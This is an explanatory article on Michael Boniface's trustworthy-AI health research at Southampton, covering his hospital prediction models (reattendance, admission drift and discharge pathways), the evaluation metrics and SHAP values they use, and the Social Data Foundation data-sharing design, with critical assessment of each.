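# Michael Boniface's work on trustworthy AI in healthcare

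## Michael Boniface and his health AI programme

Michael Boniface is an engineer and professorial fellow of information technology at the University of Southampton, where he directs the IT Innovation Centre, an applied research group in the School of Electronics and Computer Science. Since about 2019 his research has turned to AI for health and social care. He and his colleagues build models that predict what hospital patients will need, group people with several illnesses by similar needs, design tools for patients at home, and work out rules for sharing the sensitive data this research uses. University Hospital Southampton NHS Foundation Trust (UHS), the local public hospital trust, supplies data and clinical partners for much of the work. Nearly all the papers are co-written, and the first author is often someone other than Boniface.

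### From networks to hospitals

Boniface came to health late. SEMANTiCS's conference biography, *Michael Boniface*, lists a BEng in multimedia communications and several years at Nortel Networks making telecommunications systems interoperate. He joined IT Innovation in 2000. For the next decade, according to his University of Southampton profile, he worked on federated computing, which lets separate organisations pool data and machines while each keeps control of its own. This requires agreements about who may use what and on what terms, and software to enforce them.

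After 2010 he moved on to large European technology trials. EXPERIMEDIA (2011–2015, €10.8 million) tested social and networked media at real venues, including a mixed-reality ski competition that the BBC covered. FLAME (2017–2020) deployed a platform for 5G services in Bristol, Barcelona, London and Sicily, where 24 companies ran more than 30 trials on it. The university's own profile, which is promotional in tone, gives a total of over 50 real-world trials.

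The health work draws a good deal on this. Hospitals, councils and GP practices hold data under different rules and want to keep control of it, which is roughly the problem federated computing was designed to solve. One current project, SYNTHEMA, uses federated learning (training one model across several sites without moving the data) to study rare diseases across borders.

In 2019 Boniface provided strategic leadership to a regional coalition for digital health research. Its founding document (Boniface, Gillespie and colleagues, 2020, in *CIDHR*) had a hospital physician and the head of the regional NHS innovation network among its lead authors.

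### Which roles are current

His university profile is out of date in at least one respect. It lists him as leader of the Workforce and Health Systems theme at the Applied Research Collaboration (ARC) Wessex, a regional partnership that studies practical problems in health and social care. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funder, funds ARC Wessex. ARC Wessex's *Workforce & Health Systems* describes the same post, but that theme belonged to the first ARC, which began in 2019.

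Boniface has since become co-director of the new ARC Wessex, which started in April 2026 and runs to April 2031. The University of Southampton's *WSI Associate Director Professor Michael Boniface appointed to key research role* (2025) announced him as co-director designate, and NIHR awarded the new ARC £16.3 million in October 2025. The university's *Over £16 million for health and care research* (2025) calls him co-director in one place and deputy director in another, but ARC Wessex's *About us* lists Catherine Bowen as director and Boniface as co-director. He oversees the five research themes and is one of three leads for Data & Technology, according to ARC Wessex's *Applied Research Collaboration Wessex 2026-2031* (2026).

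The profile also calls him deputy director, and a few lines later impact director, of the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub. The hub brought together Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London at the centre of a £33 million national programme. He probably no longer holds this role, because Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* looks back on the TAS programme for lessons, and Gopal Ramchurn, the hub's lead researcher, now heads Responsible AI UK, a £31 million project.

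Two other listed roles appear to be current. The Web Science Institute's *WSI Annual Report 2025* (2025) still lists him as an associate director. He is also a co-investigator in the Data, Health and Society theme of the Southampton Biomedical Research Centre (BRC), a partnership of the university and UHS with over 600 researchers. IT Innovation Centre's *Southampton Biomedical Research Centre* describes a 60-month grant and lists his centre as a co-leader of the theme.

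### What the programme covers

The health programme has four strands. The first is hospital flow, the movement of patients through and out of hospital. The IT Innovation Centre's *DS4SmartDischarge* reports that around 200 UHS patients, occupying about 20% of beds, are well enough to leave but are waiting for community care. The second is multiple long-term conditions, where the main projects are MELD-B and Cluster-AIM. The third is self-management, with tools for people with diabetes or lung disease. The fourth is data governance, including a proposed institution for sharing health and social care data and a method for assessing risks to trustworthiness.

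MELD-B studies why some people develop several long-term illnesses before the age of 65, and when someone could have intervened. This is difficult because no single dataset covers a whole life well. Birth cohort studies record childhood in detail but include relatively few people. Routine health records cover far more people but contain little about their upbringing.

IT Innovation Centre's *MELD B* sets out the way round this:

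- The team first asks patients, carers and professionals what makes a combination of illnesses burdensome.
- It then uses AI methods to find clusters of burdensome illness in the routine records.
- It matches people from the birth cohorts into those clusters and looks back at their early lives for risk factors.
- Finally, it models what might have happened had an intervention changed several of those factors at a given age.

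The last step is the least certain, because it works only if the early-life factors cause the later illness and aren't merely correlated with it. *A conceptual framework for characterising lifecourse determinants of multiple long-term condition multimorbidity* (2023) lays part of the groundwork by mapping the early-life influences, from before conception to age 18, that such a model would have to account for.

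Boniface's role in MELD-B is narrower than his profile suggests. The profile describes him as leading AI research on prevention, but the ISRCTN registry entry, *Multidisciplinary ecosystem to study lifecourse determinants and prevention of early-onset burdensome multimorbidity*, lists Nisreen Alwan as principal investigator. He is fourth author on the protocol of the same title (Fraser, Stannard and colleagues, 2023). His centre leads the work on data access and harmonisation, which means making datasets comparable when they record the same thing in different ways.

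Cluster-AIM groups people by social circumstances as well as by diagnosis, because two people with the same illnesses may need different help if one can't afford heating or can't get to the clinic. The University of Southampton's *Using AI to better understand multiple long-term conditions* (2021) gives mobility and finances as examples of these social factors. Hajira Dambha-Miller leads the project, working with researchers at Oxford.

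A clustering algorithm will always return clusters, whether or not they are meaningful, and there is no correct answer to check them against. The design therefore compares the algorithm's clusters with ones that experts draw up, according to IT Innovation Centre's *Cluster-AIM*. Boniface's centre co-leads this part of the work. He also co-authored the protocol, *Development and Validation of Population Clusters for Integrating Health and Social Care*, with Dambha-Miller, Simpson and many others.

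In *Value of using artificial intelligence derived clusters by health and social care need in primary care*, Holt and colleagues (2025) then took the idea to potential users. They recruited adults with more than one condition from a list of 59, along with GPs, nurses, charity workers and unpaid carers. They concluded that clusters could help clinicians decide what to raise with a patient first. This is some evidence that the idea makes sense to users, but it doesn't show whether clusters improve care, which is harder to establish.

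### How a university team works with a hospital trust

The trust holds the records and is legally responsible for them, while the university has the people who build models. Before modelling starts, someone at the trust has to select the patients and prepare their data. *The Social Data Foundation model* (Boniface, Carmichael and colleagues, 2022) lists the tasks as removing identifying details, cleaning the records, checking their quality, and giving each patient the same code in every dataset so that analysts can link the records.

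This is pseudonymisation, in which a code replaces the name and NHS number. The records are not anonymous, because whoever holds the key can reverse the process, and an unusual combination of age, illness and dates can identify a person even without it. UK data protection law therefore still treats such records as personal data, at least when they are held by anyone who can access the key.

Ethics approval comes next, and the route depends on the study. Research that uses NHS records generally goes through the Integrated Research Application System, the UK's common application form for health research, and MELD-B has a number in that system. A faculty committee at Southampton approved the study by Holt and colleagues, who recruited volunteers able to consent for themselves.

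*Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, by Duckworth, Burns and colleagues, has eight authors, four of whom have UHS affiliations. Hospital staff know what a field in the record means and when someone fills it in. If a nurse usually enters a code on the day of discharge, a model meant to run at admission can't use that code, however predictive it is. A drawback is that the people who supply the data and might adopt the tool also co-wrote the paper that evaluates it.

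### The learning health system

The Southampton group calls the intended result of this work a learning health system. Foley and Horwitz describe the idea as a cycle of capturing data from practice, turning it into knowledge, and putting that knowledge back into practice, which then repeats with data from the changed practice. A hospital that builds and publishes a good prediction model has completed the first two steps, but it still has to use the model in practice.

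This is the stated aim of the BRC theme that Boniface's centre co-leads. The University of Southampton's *Data, Health and Society* describes building such a system from "trusted, trustworthy data" and counts over 80 data science projects in recent years. That count gives little indication of how many projects changed care. Foley and Horwitz are fairly sceptical on this point and think people have talked about the aspiration more than they have delivered it.

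ARC Wessex nearly concedes the same about its own first phase. In its 2026 plan, it says that projects often finished successfully, but uptake of the results depended on staff skills, commissioning and other things outside the researchers' control. The new ARC makes adoption its central challenge. For comparison, *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* (Despraz, Matusiak and colleagues, 2026) is a Lausanne team's before-and-after study of a learning health system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. This design at least covers the last step of the cycle, though other changes in the hospital over the same period can distort the comparison.

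There is little evidence of whether Boniface personally holds this view. His public statements are short, come from press releases and don't use the term "learning health system". In July 2025 he told the university that innovative use of health data would be integral to moving health and social care "from analogue to digital", in a passage that largely reworks the general statement on his profile. That October he said that the ARC was working with partners to "build the systems that can use and sustain innovation", which is at least in the spirit of a learning health system because it emphasises uptake. The one talk listed in his conference biography, from 2016, is about risk management in the marine industry. His views on AI in health have to be inferred mainly from joint papers, which present a team's views.

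### Trust and trustworthiness

Those papers use both "trust" and "trustworthiness", which mean different things. Trust is something people give, while trustworthiness is whatever makes a person, institution or system deserve it. Either can exist without the other, since patients can trust a careless data company or refuse to trust a careful hospital. The TAS Hub wanted systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice".

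For the content of trustworthiness, Boniface, Carmichael and colleagues borrow from a 1995 model of trust in organisations by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. In that model, to trust someone is to be willing to be vulnerable to what they do, and three qualities bear on whether that is wise:

- **Ability** is competence at the task in hand. A hospital that shares data needs to be good at keeping it secure.
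- **Benevolence** is goodwill towards the person who is trusting. The hospital should want the data to help patients, and not only to bring in income.
- **Integrity** is holding to principles that the other person accepts. If the hospital promised not to pass records to insurers, it doesn't.

Mayer and colleagues had people and organisations in mind, so their list needs some care when applied to software. A prediction model can be accurate, which is a kind of ability, but benevolence and integrity have to come from the people who build, buy and run it. A paper that reports only accuracy therefore covers just one of the three qualities.

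Boniface, Carmichael and colleagues also say that an institution must first demonstrate trustworthiness through how it operates and what it achieves, which then encourages people to trust it. That seems right as advice, but people don't always notice good conduct, so trust may not follow. The paper also isn't wholly consistent. It quotes a definition of social licence (the informal public approval that data use needs beyond being legal) in which "trustworthy" means "trusted to be in line with the values and expectations" of the public. By that definition, an institution that deceived everyone into trusting it would count as trustworthy.

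### How to train and score a prediction model

Ability is the easiest of the three to measure. A team starts with past patients whose outcomes it knows. For each patient, it gives a learning algorithm the outcome and the information that was available at the moment of prediction, such as on arrival at hospital. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model's predictions fit the outcomes as closely as possible.

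A flexible enough model can fit its training examples closely by, in effect, memorising them. The team therefore sets some patients aside before training, as test data, and scores the model only on them. All of a patient's visits must be in the same set. If one person's January visit is in the training data and their March visit is in the test data, the model may score well by matching details specific to that person. Testing on patients from a later period is stricter and closer to how a hospital would use the model.

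The Southampton papers repeatedly use two scores, AUROC and average precision. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. Random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Average precision summarises the share of flagged patients who truly have the outcome, across all possible thresholds for flagging a patient.

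Suppose two of ten held-out patients need social care after leaving hospital. The model ranks all ten by risk and places those two first and fourth.

For AUROC, pair each of the two with each of the other eight, which makes 16 pairs. The patient in first place outranks all eight of the others and the patient in fourth place outranks six, so the model gets 14 pairs right:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{8 + 6}{16} = 0.875$$

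For average precision, go down the list and stop at each patient who needed care. At first place, one patient out of one needed it. At fourth place, it is two out of four:

$$\text{Average precision} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{4}\right) = 0.75$$

Suppose the outcome were rarer, with each of the eight patients who didn't need care replaced by ten with the same score, making 80 in all. The model would rank 140 of 160 pairs correctly, so AUROC would still be 0.875. But 20 patients who didn't need care would now rank above the second patient who did, so the last fraction would fall from 2/4 to 2/22 and average precision would drop to about 0.55.

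This is why average precision is hard to interpret without knowing how common the outcome is. A random ranking scores roughly the outcome's frequency, which is 0.2 in the first group and about 0.02 in the second, so the second group's 0.55 is the bigger improvement on chance. However, to find both patients, a nurse going down the list would check four people in the first group and 22 in the second, even though AUROC is the same for both groups.

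Both scores depend only on how the model ranks patients by risk. A model could rank everyone perfectly and still predict a 60% risk for people whose true risk is 20%. A separate calibration test checks for this by comparing predicted risks with how often the outcome happens.

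## Prediction models for emergency care and discharge in Southampton

The Southampton group has published three prediction models built on UHS records. The first predicts which emergency patients will come back within three days of going home, the second predicts which emergency patients the hospital will admit, and the third predicts what care inpatients will need after they leave. Francis Chmiel led the first study and Christopher Duckworth led the other two. Boniface co-authored all three.

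Each model uses XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It handles missing values, which are common in hospital records. The studies are all retrospective, meaning that the team ran the models on old records and no clinician saw a prediction while treating a patient.

### Returns within 72 hours

In *Using explainable machine learning to identify patients at risk of reattendance*, Chmiel, Burns and colleagues (2021) built a model to flag patients at discharge who might soon return, because an early return can mean that staff missed a serious illness the first time. They trained it on 35,447 attendances and tested it on 8,847 attendances by other patients. It had an AUROC of 0.747 and an average precision of 0.233. About 5% of the test attendances led to a return, so the average precision is nearly five times that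 of a random ranking, but the model is still a fairly weak predictor.

They suggest using the model as an alarm for only a minority of patients. At one setting it would flag 1.7% of discharges, about two a day, and roughly 44% of those patients would come back, but it would miss 85% of returns. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a busy department, where staff soon ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, but it limits how much the model could help.

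Most of the predictive power comes from medical history. A model that used only past conditions reached an AUROC of 0.708 in validation. This history comes from earlier UHS discharge summaries, so someone with several illnesses who has never been to the hospital appears healthy in the data. Chmiel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding GP records. They also call for tests at other hospitals and randomised trials before anyone relies on the model.

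This work appears to come from TriagED, a 12-month project with UHS that the Alan Turing Institute funded, according to IT Innovation.

### Admissions before and during COVID-19

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, built a model that predicts at triage, when staff first sort patients by urgency, whether the hospital will admit a patient. It uses the patient's age, mode of arrival, complaint, vital signs and past conditions. The team was mainly interested in how changes in the hospital affect such a model.

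They distinguish two kinds of change. Write $x$ for the inputs, $y$ for the outcome and $P_t$ for probabilities at time $t$. Data drift is a change in the patients or records that the model receives:

$$P_t(x) \neq P_{t+t'}(x)$$

Concept drift is a change in how those inputs relate to the outcome:

$$P_t(y \mid x) \neq P_{t+t'}(y \mid x)$$

Data drift occurs if, for example, fewer people come in with minor wounds, and concept drift occurs if doctors start sending home the sort of patient they used to admit.

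The team trained the model on 40,309 attendances from April 2019 onwards. They tested it on 37,367 later attendances from before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020, and on 4,726 from the lockdown to the end of April. AUROC fell from 0.856 before the lockdown to 0.826 after it began. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so the drop is probably real, but it's small given that far fewer people were walking in and those who came were older and sicker.

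Average precision rose over the same period because more patients needed admission, not because the model improved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 patients need admission. If the model flags 75% of them (225) and wrongly flags 20% of the other 700 (140), 62% of its flags are right. If 500 of the 1,000 need admission and the model still flags 75% of them (375) but wrongly flags 25% of the rest (125), 75% of its flags are right, even though its false-alarm rate has risen. In the real data too, when the team set the model to identify 75% of admissions, its false-alarm rate was higher during the pandemic.

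### SHAP values

XGBoost doesn't show which inputs drove each prediction, so the team calculated SHAP values. These measure how much each input contributed to the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction. They come from a game theory method for dividing a payout among players who earned it together, with the inputs as the players and this difference as the payout.

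The complication is that an input's effect depends on what the model already has. Suppose the average predicted risk is 30%. Adding only the fact that a patient came by ambulance raises it to 50%, adding only her age raises it to 40%, and adding both raises it to 70%. The ambulance is worth 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 25 points. Age is worth 10 or 20, so it gets 15. Together they make 40 points, which is exactly the gap between 30% and 70%. With $n$ inputs, the method averages over every possible order:

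$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[f(\text{inputs up to and including } i) - f(\text{inputs before } i)\right]$$

Duckworth and colleagues overstate the case when they say that SHAP offers "theoretical guarantees of trustworthiness". The guarantees cover how SHAP divides credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, for example that the values add up to the prediction. They hold equally when the model predicts badly.

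To follow an input's importance over time, the team drops the minus signs and divides each value by the attendance's total:

$$s_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

If three inputs have SHAP values of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, their sizes add up to 1, so their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The team then averages the shares for each week.

Without this step, all inputs would have seemed more important during the pandemic, because the admission rate rose and the SHAP values grew along with the predicted risks. A patient with values of 1.2, 0.6 and −0.2 gets the same 60%, 30% and 10%, so the change in overall size doesn't affect the percentages.

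The drawback is that shares always add up to 100%. If the first value rose from 0.6 to 1.6 and the others stayed the same, the shares would become 80%, 15% and 5%. The second input would seem half as important as before, even though its contribution hadn't changed.

### Can the shares warn of drift?

Respiration rate's share rose from December 2019, possibly because of flu, and again in March 2020, before AUROC clearly dropped. The weekly AUROC was still within its usual margin of error in the first weeks of March. Duckworth and colleagues propose that hospitals could track these shares as an early warning that a model needs retraining and that a new illness is spreading.

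The team didn't test this as an alarm. They set no threshold, so the results don't show when an alarm would have gone off or how often it would have been false. In December the share rose while the model continued to perform normally, so a hospital that retrained in response would probably have gained little. The data cover 13 months at one hospital, including only one winter and the start of one pandemic. The team also chose which inputs to plot by finding those whose importance changed most after COVID-19 arrived, which nobody could have done in advance.

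UHS used vital signs to assess COVID-19 risk, so staff recorded them for many more patients, which is probably part of the reason respiration rate became more important to the model. Counting blank fields might also have revealed the change. Duckworth and colleagues argue that SHAP is better than tests on the raw inputs because it shows how much a change matters to the model. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the two directly.

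The method looks more useful for working out what has changed. At first the hospital's system had no COVID-19 category, so staff often entered "unwell adult" as the complaint and put symptoms such as low blood oxygen in a more detailed triage field. The complaint's share fell and the detailed field's share rose. Anyone maintaining the model could see from these shifts that record-keeping had changed, which they couldn't see from AUROC alone.

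Concept drift is harder to detect because, after training, SHAP values depend only on the model and its inputs. If doctors changed whom they admitted, the predictions could become less accurate while the SHAP values stayed the same. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that a falling AUROC with stable SHAP values would point to concept drift, but they list being unable to detect it formally as a limitation. Both kinds of drift may well have happened at once in spring 2020, and the study can't separate them.

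The most direct later challenge comes from Perth, Western Australia. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years. They cite the Southampton study and suggest that earlier work may have missed long-term drift by using short test periods or focusing on AUROC. In their data, AUROC held up, averaging 0.875, but calibration got worse. When they summed the predicted risks to forecast daily admissions, the forecasts were off by an average of 7.4 beds. Retraining every six months reduced that error to 4.0 beds.

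This is a fair criticism of the Southampton study, whose pandemic test lasted under six weeks and measured only how well the model ranked patients. The Perth results also show how hard it is to choose an alarm threshold. Williams and colleagues measured how far each input had drifted using a standard index, on which a value above 0.25 counts as substantial drift. The index for the patient's complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, so an alarm set at that level would have been on almost constantly.

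### Predicting the discharge pathway

NHS England sorts hospital discharges into four pathways. Burns, Duckworth and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of accurate initial discharge planning and inpatient transfers of care*, a companion study of UHS patients with Boniface as a co-author, describe them roughly as follows:

- Pathway 0 is a simple discharge, or the restart of a care package that the patient already had.
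- Pathway 1 is a return home with extra support, such as therapy or care visits.
- Pathway 2 is a temporary bed elsewhere, for example for rehabilitation.
- Pathway 3 is a permanent care home place or another long-term bed.

Care on the higher pathways takes longer to arrange, so it helps to know early who will need it. UHS procedure calls for a first assessment within 24 hours of admission. In their 2025 study, Duckworth and colleagues tried to predict the pathway at admission, using basic patient details, emergency department records and the patient's earlier stays and discharges. They used 51,754 stays of more than two days from 2021 and 2022, of which 69% ended on Pathway 0, 13% on Pathway 1, 11% on Pathway 2 and 7% on Pathway 3.

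The model came out of PROCED, a project that Boniface led jointly with Carlos Lamas Fernandez, according to NIHR ARC Wessex's *PROCED*. The project was meant to schedule care services as well as predict who would need them, but the 2025 paper covers only prediction. Discharges that need onward care were also the first use case for the Social Data Foundation, the group's proposed data-sharing institution. IT Innovation led a related project, DS4SmartDischarge, which looked for the causes of delay to inform winter policy. The national institute Health Data Research UK funded it.

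The main test used 9,177 stays by patients who weren't in the training data. The model separated patients who needed onward care from those who didn't with an AUROC of 0.915. It was worse at telling the individual pathways apart, with an overall AUROC of 0.845.

The team then used a logistic regression, a much simpler model, to combine XGBoost's probabilities for the four pathways with the pathway the clinician had entered in the first 24 hours. The idea is that a clinician can look at the patient and talk to the family, while XGBoost can use more history than a person can keep in mind. AUROC rose to 0.936. The paper's results section defines this measure as separating patients with any onward need from those with none, but its discussion section presents the rise as better recognition of Pathways 2 and 3.

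The team also tested the model on the last three months of 2022. Since about March, more patients had been leaving on Pathway 1 and fewer on Pathway 3, probably because discharge policy changed. The model was slightly biased towards Pathway 1 in this test. Duckworth and colleagues call this potential data drift. But if similar patients were now going to different places, the change was concept drift by the 2021 definition, and SHAP values alone wouldn't reveal it.

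### Clinicians and the combined model

Only 4,076 of the 9,177 test stays (44%) had a first-day assessment to compare with. The paper's figure of 46.7% counts 4,283 updates, some of which belong to the same stay.

Recall here means the share of patients ending on a pathway for whom the early prediction was right:

| Final pathway | Clinicians in first 24 hours | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 88% |
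| 2 | 15% | 41% |
| 3 | 40% | 49% |

Clinicians were also better at identifying Pathway 1.

The first row shows that the combined model does worse on patients who needed no new care. It wrongly put 12 out of every 100 on a higher pathway, while clinicians put two there. Because Pathway 0 is so common, these extra errors would affect many people. If the assessed stays had the same mix of pathways as the whole cohort, then for every 1,000 patients the combined model would get about 35 more people right on Pathways 2 and 3 and about 70 more people wrong on Pathway 0. Whether that's worth it depends on what staff do with a flag. An unnecessary second look does little harm, but Duckworth and colleagues warn that over-prescribing care could delay places for other people.

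Much of this pattern arises because the team weighted each pathway in training in inverse proportion to how common it was, so one Pathway 3 patient counted about as much as ten Pathway 0 patients. This pushes borderline cases towards the higher pathways. The comparison therefore doesn't separate skill from caution, because a clinician who suspected care needs more readily would also catch more of them and raise more false alarms. A fairer test would adjust the model until it made as few mistakes on Pathway 0 as clinicians do, and then compare recall on the other pathways. Duckworth and colleagues describe the model alone as "comparable" to clinicians, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

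Weighting can also distort the predicted risks. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (2026), Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues balanced their training data for a similar reason, and their model was initially poorly calibrated. Refitting the probabilities to real outcomes cut the calibration error from 0.323 to 0.138 and left AUROC at 0.822. The Southampton team scored its model on F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall), AUROC and average precision, none of which measures calibration.

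The model is trained to predict the last pathway staff recorded before discharge, which isn't necessarily the care the patient needed. If someone could have managed at home but no home care was available, the record might show a temporary bed. A model trained on such records would learn to make predictions that reflect the shortage of home care as well as patients' needs.

This target also inflates the clinicians' measured performance. If a clinician enters Pathway 0 on the first day and nobody updates it, that entry is also the final one and counts as correct by default. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this about their own measure, which uses the same discharge records. The combined model's measured performance is also somewhat inflated because the clinician's entry is one of its inputs.

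### Would better predictions shorten stays?

The case for the model depends on a wrong first pathway causing delay. Burns and colleagues looked at 65,491 UHS stays and found delays in about 75% of those where the first and final pathways differed, against 19% of those where they matched. The odds of delay were 13 times higher when the pathways differed, but 2.7 times higher after adjustment for the final pathway, ward moves, age, illnesses and other factors. So most of the raw difference came from complicated patients being more likely both to change pathway and to wait.

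Some of what remains may have the same explanation. A patient who has a stroke on the ward will need a new plan and a longer stay, and no prediction at admission could have prevented either. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that plans can look inaccurate only in hindsight. Duckworth and colleagues go further than this evidence supports when they write that a more accurate combined model "will directly reduce the likelihood of delay".

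The combined model also makes its big improvement on Pathway 2, although gains on other pathways would help more. A wrong first pathway raised the odds of delay 1.8 times for patients who ended on Pathway 2, the smallest effect of the four pathways, compared with about 4.5 times for those who ended on Pathway 3.

### Reception and use

The discharge model has had little visible outside scrutiny. Ghazalbash and colleagues, who studied about 9 million hospital admissions of older people in Ontario, don't cite the Southampton work. Their AUROC of 0.82 isn't directly comparable, because they predicted delay, which depends partly on whether care is available, and not the type of care a patient needs. The same applies to the 0.70 that Davy, Hill and colleagues (2021) report for an earlier English model, from Stoke, in *A predictive model for identifying patients at risk of delayed transfer*. The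 Ontario team checked whether its model worked equally well for women, rural residents and people in unstable housing. The subgroups that Duckworth and colleagues report are patients without earlier stays or discharge plans, and patients who didn't come through the emergency department, and performance held up for all of them.

None of the three UHS studies tested whether SHAP explanations help clinicians make better decisions, which is a common gap. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) reviewed 89 publications and found no common practice of checking explanations with clinicians or measuring their quality.

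A follow-up project, PROCED-DST, is meant to turn the discharge model into a tool for hospital staff, which clinicians and patients will help design. HDR UK's *PROCED-DST* gives December 2024 as the latest approval date and includes a plan to test the model on data from Portsmouth's hospital trust. The entry lists no results, and no Portsmouth findings appear to be public. The University of Southampton says the original model "works well", but describes the tool as something the project will demonstrate. UHS doesn't appear to have put any of the three models into routine use, though hospitals don't always announce when they do.

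## Sharing health data and assessing trustworthiness risks

UHS's records can show that a patient needs care visits after leaving hospital, but not what care people in each area already receive. Southampton City Council holds that information. Linking the two could reveal where care is short, but it would also combine sensitive details about many people. To address this, Boniface and his colleagues designed an institution for sharing such data, the Social Data Foundation, and adapted a cybersecurity method to assess the risks of data sharing and, later, of AI systems.

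### Why data holders hesitate

In November 2020, Boniface, Carmichael and colleagues proposed the institution in a white paper, *A blueprint for a social data foundation*. The university, UHS and the council signed a memorandum of understanding in 2021. The researchers then set out the full design in a 2022 article in *Data & Policy*, again with Boniface as first author.

Data holders have typically shared health records by releasing copies. A hospital approves an applicant, removes the names and sends the records. After that it can't easily see who opens the copy, what they link it to or what they produce from it. Records that identify nobody on their own may identify people when combined with another dataset. In the 2022 article, Boniface and colleagues argue that this loss of control makes data holders cautious, so they share only totals where individual records would be more useful, or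 share nothing.

The usual remedy is a trusted research environment, a secure computing space where approved researchers analyse the data without taking it away. The NHS now calls this a secure data environment. These environments existed well before the Southampton proposal, which adds a plan for who should govern them and for software to enforce the governors' decisions.

Data use needs a social licence as well as legal compliance. The standard British example is care.data, which NHS England launched in 2013 to collect GP records centrally. The scheme had a legal basis, but many patients and doctors objected, and the government closed it in 2016.

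Boniface and colleagues want the foundation to earn this licence by measuring the benefits and risks of its projects and publishing the findings. Their measures include whether a project's results match its strategy and whether services improve, but none covers public approval.

### Five Safes Plus One

The design uses a checklist that dates from 2003, when the Office for National Statistics needed a way to describe access to its data. The UK Health Data Research Alliance later added a sixth item, "safe return":

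- **Safe people:** only vetted researchers get access.
- **Safe projects:** each project is legal and ethical and could benefit the public.
- **Safe setting:** the computing space and the organisation running it are secure.
- **Safe data:** the records don't identify people, and this stays true throughout the project.
- **Safe outputs:** no results leave without authorisation.
- **Safe return:** the hospital may recombine results with its own records, which could identify patients, only if the rules allow it and those patients consent.

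Safe return matters especially for prediction models. If a study finds that some patients are at high risk, the hospital will want to know who they are so that it can help them, which means deliberately undoing the de-identification.

Data holders can apply each of the Five Safes more or less strictly. For example, they might accept a less experienced researcher if the records are less detailed. The drawback is that two organisations can both claim to follow the Five Safes while applying very different standards.

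### How large should it be?

Boniface and colleagues also borrow the idea of a "diameter of trust" from the campaign group medConfidential, which concerns how large a data institution can grow while remaining trustworthy. The considerations are how well the institution can engage with citizens, where patients travel for care, whether there are enough people for useful analysis, and whether the institution can combine data on health and its wider causes in near real time.

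These considerations can conflict. A city is small enough for residents to have a say, but a study of a rare illness needs more patients than one city has, and people cross boundaries for specialist treatment. Southampton's services cover about 1.8 million people, or 3.7 million when specialist care is included. The idea is useful for deciding what to ask before a new member joins, but it doesn't give a maximum size.

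### One project, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to link UHS discharge records to council care records. Under the 2022 design, the project would run roughly as follows:

1. The researcher fills in a template that states which records the project needs, how long it will keep them, and why the work is legal, ethical and useful.
2. The foundation checks the researcher's background and the evidence, then approves or rejects the project.
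3. If it approves, it creates a workspace that is isolated from every other project.
4. The researcher agrees terms with UHS and the council, and the foundation loads their data into the workspace.
5. Analysts who have accepted the project's rules run queries there, but can't download the records.
6. The system checks results before anyone sees them, and a further quality check comes before publication.

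The design relies on functional anonymisation, which means controlling both the data and its setting until the risk of identifying someone is acceptably low. Whether a record is anonymous depends partly on who is looking at it and what other data they have. For example, a table of ages and postcodes may be safe in a locked workspace but could identify people if it were on a laptop that also holds the electoral register. The foundation would therefore assess each combination of datasets separately.

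In one version of the design, the data stay with UHS and the council, and the system sends queries to both. It checks the risk that people could be identified at each of the two data holders, after linking their answers, and after the analysis. This version gives data holders the most control. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes better use of data, reports that the team chose a "centralised and query-based" option after weighing control, risk, usefulness and feasibility.

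Each party would hold a copy of a shared ledger that recorded every action, so nobody could alter the history unnoticed. Small programs called smart contracts would block any query that broke a data holder's terms. If the council prohibited linking, its data wouldn't be available to the linking program.

Smart contracts can enforce rules that a computer can check, such as "no linking", but they can't determine whether a project serves the public. The ledger deters misuse only if someone reads it. Boniface and colleagues also acknowledge that they had yet to specify the contracts' functions and the licence terms to enforce.

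### Citizens and the Independent Guardian

Citizens, data holders and data users must all have representatives on the foundation's board. The citizen representatives would run the programme through which residents help design services and exercise their rights over their data. This gives them a say in the rules, which is more than most consultation offers.

However, Boniface and colleagues define these representatives as "experts in patient/service user voice", who aren't necessarily ordinary patients. They don't say how many seats the representatives would have, which matters because a single representative on a large board could be outvoted every time. They also don't say what would happen if the representatives opposed a project that everyone else wanted.

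The Independent Guardian is a team of data governance experts outside the board. It would help write the risk rules, assess each proposed use of data against them, and audit day-to-day activity. The idea comes from the Channel Islands. Jersey's foundations law requires every foundation to have a guardian, according to *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Council.

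Jersey law requires the role, but in Southampton it would be based on an agreement between the partners. The listed duties also don't include a veto. The Guardian's independence would therefore depend a good deal on who appoints and pays it, and on whether the board has to act on its findings.

### The MELD test case

Boniface and colleagues tested the design on MELD, a smaller project that preceded MELD-B. MELD used two datasets: a study of more than 17,000 people born in one week of 1970, and the health records of 700,000 patients in Hampshire and the Isle of Wight. MELD didn't run on the foundation's platform. The team imagined a larger "MELD 2.0" and worked through how the foundation would have handled it.

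They call this validation, but also describe it as a "thought-exercise". It shows that the design has a place for each step of a realistic project, including ethics approval and two data holders with different licences. It doesn't test whether approvals would be faster, whether the checks would catch a risky query or whether residents would be happier. The claimed speed-up also depends on research authorities, which would ideally replace their web forms with systems that can read the project template.

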